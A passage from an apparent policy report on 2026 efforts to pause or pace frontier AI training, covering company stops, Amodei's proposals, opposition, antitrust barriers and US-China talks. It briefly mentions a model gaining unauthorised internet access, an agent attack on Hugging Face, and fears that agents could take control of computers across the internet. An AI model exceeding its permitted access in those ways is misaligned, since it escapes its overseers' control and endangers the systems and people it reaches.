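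Three more stops followed:

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | What came before | When work could restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Less severe incidents with its own models | After several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised access to the internet | When OpenAI was confident in its new safeguards |
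| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | January 2027, if Anthropic considers its safeguards good enough |

Each company chose for itself when to stop and what would let it restart. None of these decisions depended on what rivals did, so a rival could not break the arrangement by continuing. The stops are therefore weak evidence of whether rivals would keep a promise to one another.

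The pauses show that a leading company will accept some loss. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his company's six-week delay very substantial in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

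Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued small-scale capability research during the delay, while moving dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and preparing to move more than 100 others. The company also began testing a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its staff may use the model for safety research but not to make future models more capable.

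### Pledges that depended on others

Anthropic had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic attached. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

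A conditional pledge can supply some of the trust a stag hunt requires, but if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. Someone has to set a common date and confirm that everyone has kept to it, and nobody had that job in 2026. Anthropic had also said only what it expected to do, which is weaker than a promise.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The petition did not commit any employer to stopping, but it showed that support for a slowdown had spread to people whose skills the companies need. By late November, some staff at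 OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

### Amodei's proposal and the response

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a three-step plan on 12 September:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
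2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The essay also said that pacing does not mean halting training. Amodei wanted perhaps an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He had changed his mind partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of computers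 across the internet.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. OpenAI also matched the promise to admit evaluators. But the endorsements didn't commit any company to a particular limit, so the companies had no common rule to follow.

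Even the promise about evaluators proved hard to carry out. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

On 30 November, the companies went further and asked for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Authorities could also block the training or release of models that failed to meet safety standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their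 safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

None of these proposals is a pause as this report defines it. Under the waiting rule, a company could still train other models and improve them by other means. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

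The first reason applies mainly to a pause that leaves China out. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer matters because Anthropic's June statement seemed to make its participation depend on others, while the November essay gives reasons to refuse even if everyone else agreed. The two are compatible if Anthropic wants the option to pause but doesn't think it should do so yet, or if it would slow down rather than stop if its rivals held back.

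### Who opposed a slowdown, and why

The Trump administration objected mainly because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why the United States should refuse a pause that China also accepted.

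President Trump went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow measures meant to control and stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He described the technology as almost entirely positive but said it required great care.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits but businesses that make small custom models cannot. Amodei's principles would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which weakens this objection, but they could still discourage a new company from trying to reach the frontier.

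Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint in September, saying that a small group of companies should not write the rules for such an important technology. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also accuses Anthropic of seeking protection from competitors and questions whether its chosen evaluators are independent. It says Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

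Meta's leadership was less hostile but didn't support a joint slowdown. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His example implies that companies can judge the danger for themselves, in which case they would have less need for an agreement. But a company that slows down alone still faces the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI described.

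China's president, Xi Jinping, took a more favourable public position than Trump. He told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This was well short of an offer to stop development, but it weakens Bessent's claim that the Chinese would not pause, because neither government had publicly made the other a specific proposal.

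Financial interests also make a slowdown harder. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI put off its sale while it worked on safety.

The industry has spent heavily on politics too. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political groups opposed to strict AI regulation, had more than $100 million to start. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later signed OpenAI's call for limits. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These campaigns concern regulation in general, so they are only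 indirect evidence of how companies would fight a pause.

Companies can also lobby against rules similar to the ones they publicly request. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future had campaigned against, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted one.

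### Who could block a pause alone?

Trump could block an international pause, because an agreement without the United States would leave most of the world's AI computing capacity outside it. He could also veto a federal law, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override him. But he has no obvious way to make a company train a model it doesn't want to train, so a voluntary pause could go ahead without his support. His opposition could also disappear quickly if he changed his mind or left office.

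China could block a long pause but probably not a short one. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, but each repeat would use up more of it. A two-year American pause would almost certainly need China to join.

Meta might be able to end a voluntary pause by continuing to develop AI, since it is one of the five companies that together own most of the world's AI chips. It would need to use those chips to train a frontier model before the pause ended. If Google, OpenAI or Anthropic left, they would threaten the pause sooner, because they start much closer to the frontier. Their endorsements in September don't make them less able to wreck an agreement. A law would remove this power from all four companies, unless they persuaded the government not to pass or enforce it.

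Cohere and the businesses Sacks wants to protect have too little frontier capacity to end a pause by refusing to join. Their complaints matter because they give the administration and the competition authorities a reason to reject a pause.

### Can American companies legally agree to pause?

AI companies might not be able to agree to a joint pause legally. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by showing they had good reasons. An agreement among competitors to limit output usually belongs to this group, and a joint pause could look very much like one.

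Felstead compares the risks for different versions of a pause, drawing on the scheme by Alaga and Schuett. The last column adds whether each version would bind a company that wanted to keep going:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Binds an unwilling company? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | No |
| Each company separately hires the same auditor, who tells them when to stop | Easier to defend, but still uncertain | No |
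| The companies sign an agreement to stop | High | No |
| A law requires them to stop | Mostly disappears | Yes |

Firm commitments, notifying one another, checking compliance and punishing violations would help companies hold to a pause, but each also increases their legal risk because it helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would harm people who had never dealt with the companies. But a company that relied on this distinction could spend years in court and have to pay triple damages.

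*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that an agreement worded as a promise to slow capability development together would look much worse legally than one worded as a joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable. But the legally safer agreement would not commit the companies to stopping.

Some lawyers and executives think the companies have more freedom than this suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already provides several routes for joint safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to get a waiver to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Antitrust experts noted that US authorities had previously said companies may share information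 about cybersecurity. These arguments are convincing for research and warnings about dangerous models, but they offer much less protection for an agreement about when to train the next model.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that these statements show the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

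The case may be weak, because the companies had endorsed a direction but had not publicly agreed on a limit. The 2026 stops could also help the defence, since each company acted at a different time and for its own reasons. But the plaintiffs want an injunction as well as damages. If they won an injunction against a real pause, a few people with no chips and little political influence could end that pause.

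### What a government could do about antitrust

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, could publish guidance explaining when they would accept a joint pause. They had opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors by June. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind state attorneys general or prevent private lawsuits.

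Congress could grant an antitrust exemption that covers an agreement to stop AI development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. But a new exemption might also help companies collude for profit, so Felstead opposes a general exemption and favours a narrow one with conditions.

He considers that a legal duty to stop would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, and a law would also cover a company that refused to cooperate. Ya Libnan quotes Amodei as writing in November that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied.

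The administration showed little interest in helping. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was speaking for himself, but in October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of big business were also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

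This suspicion is reasonable, because a pause could protect today's leading companies from new competitors. It is a better argument against letting the companies write the agreement themselves than against a law that sets the terms in public. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had not passed such a law.

### What the governments agreed to instead

On 29 September, the administration and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. It is voluntary and relies on the companies to police themselves. On 3 December, officials met the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set dates for carrying it out. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these milestones:

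- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety and announces a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls should prevent models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to the summer's incidents. None of the milestones limits the training of stronger models or makes one company's restraint depend on another's. This may explain why Meta could sign the accord without supporting an industry-wide slowdown.

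The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue about AI and create a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Both said the next exchange would take place no later than November. Bessent then said a meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

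Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed superintelligence. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety. That claim deserves caution because Trump publicly rejected global regulation on the same day, and other accounts of the meeting describe much narrower commitments. BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the talks. Such limits could lengthen the American lead and give a pause more time to work, but they might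 also make China less willing to accept a pause that preserved its disadvantage.

The dialogue set no limit on frontier development and gave neither country a way to inspect the other's data centres. An incident channel would let one government warn the other about an out-of-control AI system, but it would not reveal a secret training programme. The accord's auditors could be more useful for a later pause, because they will already be working with the companies. Once somebody had the authority to order a halt, the auditors could help confirm that training had stopped.
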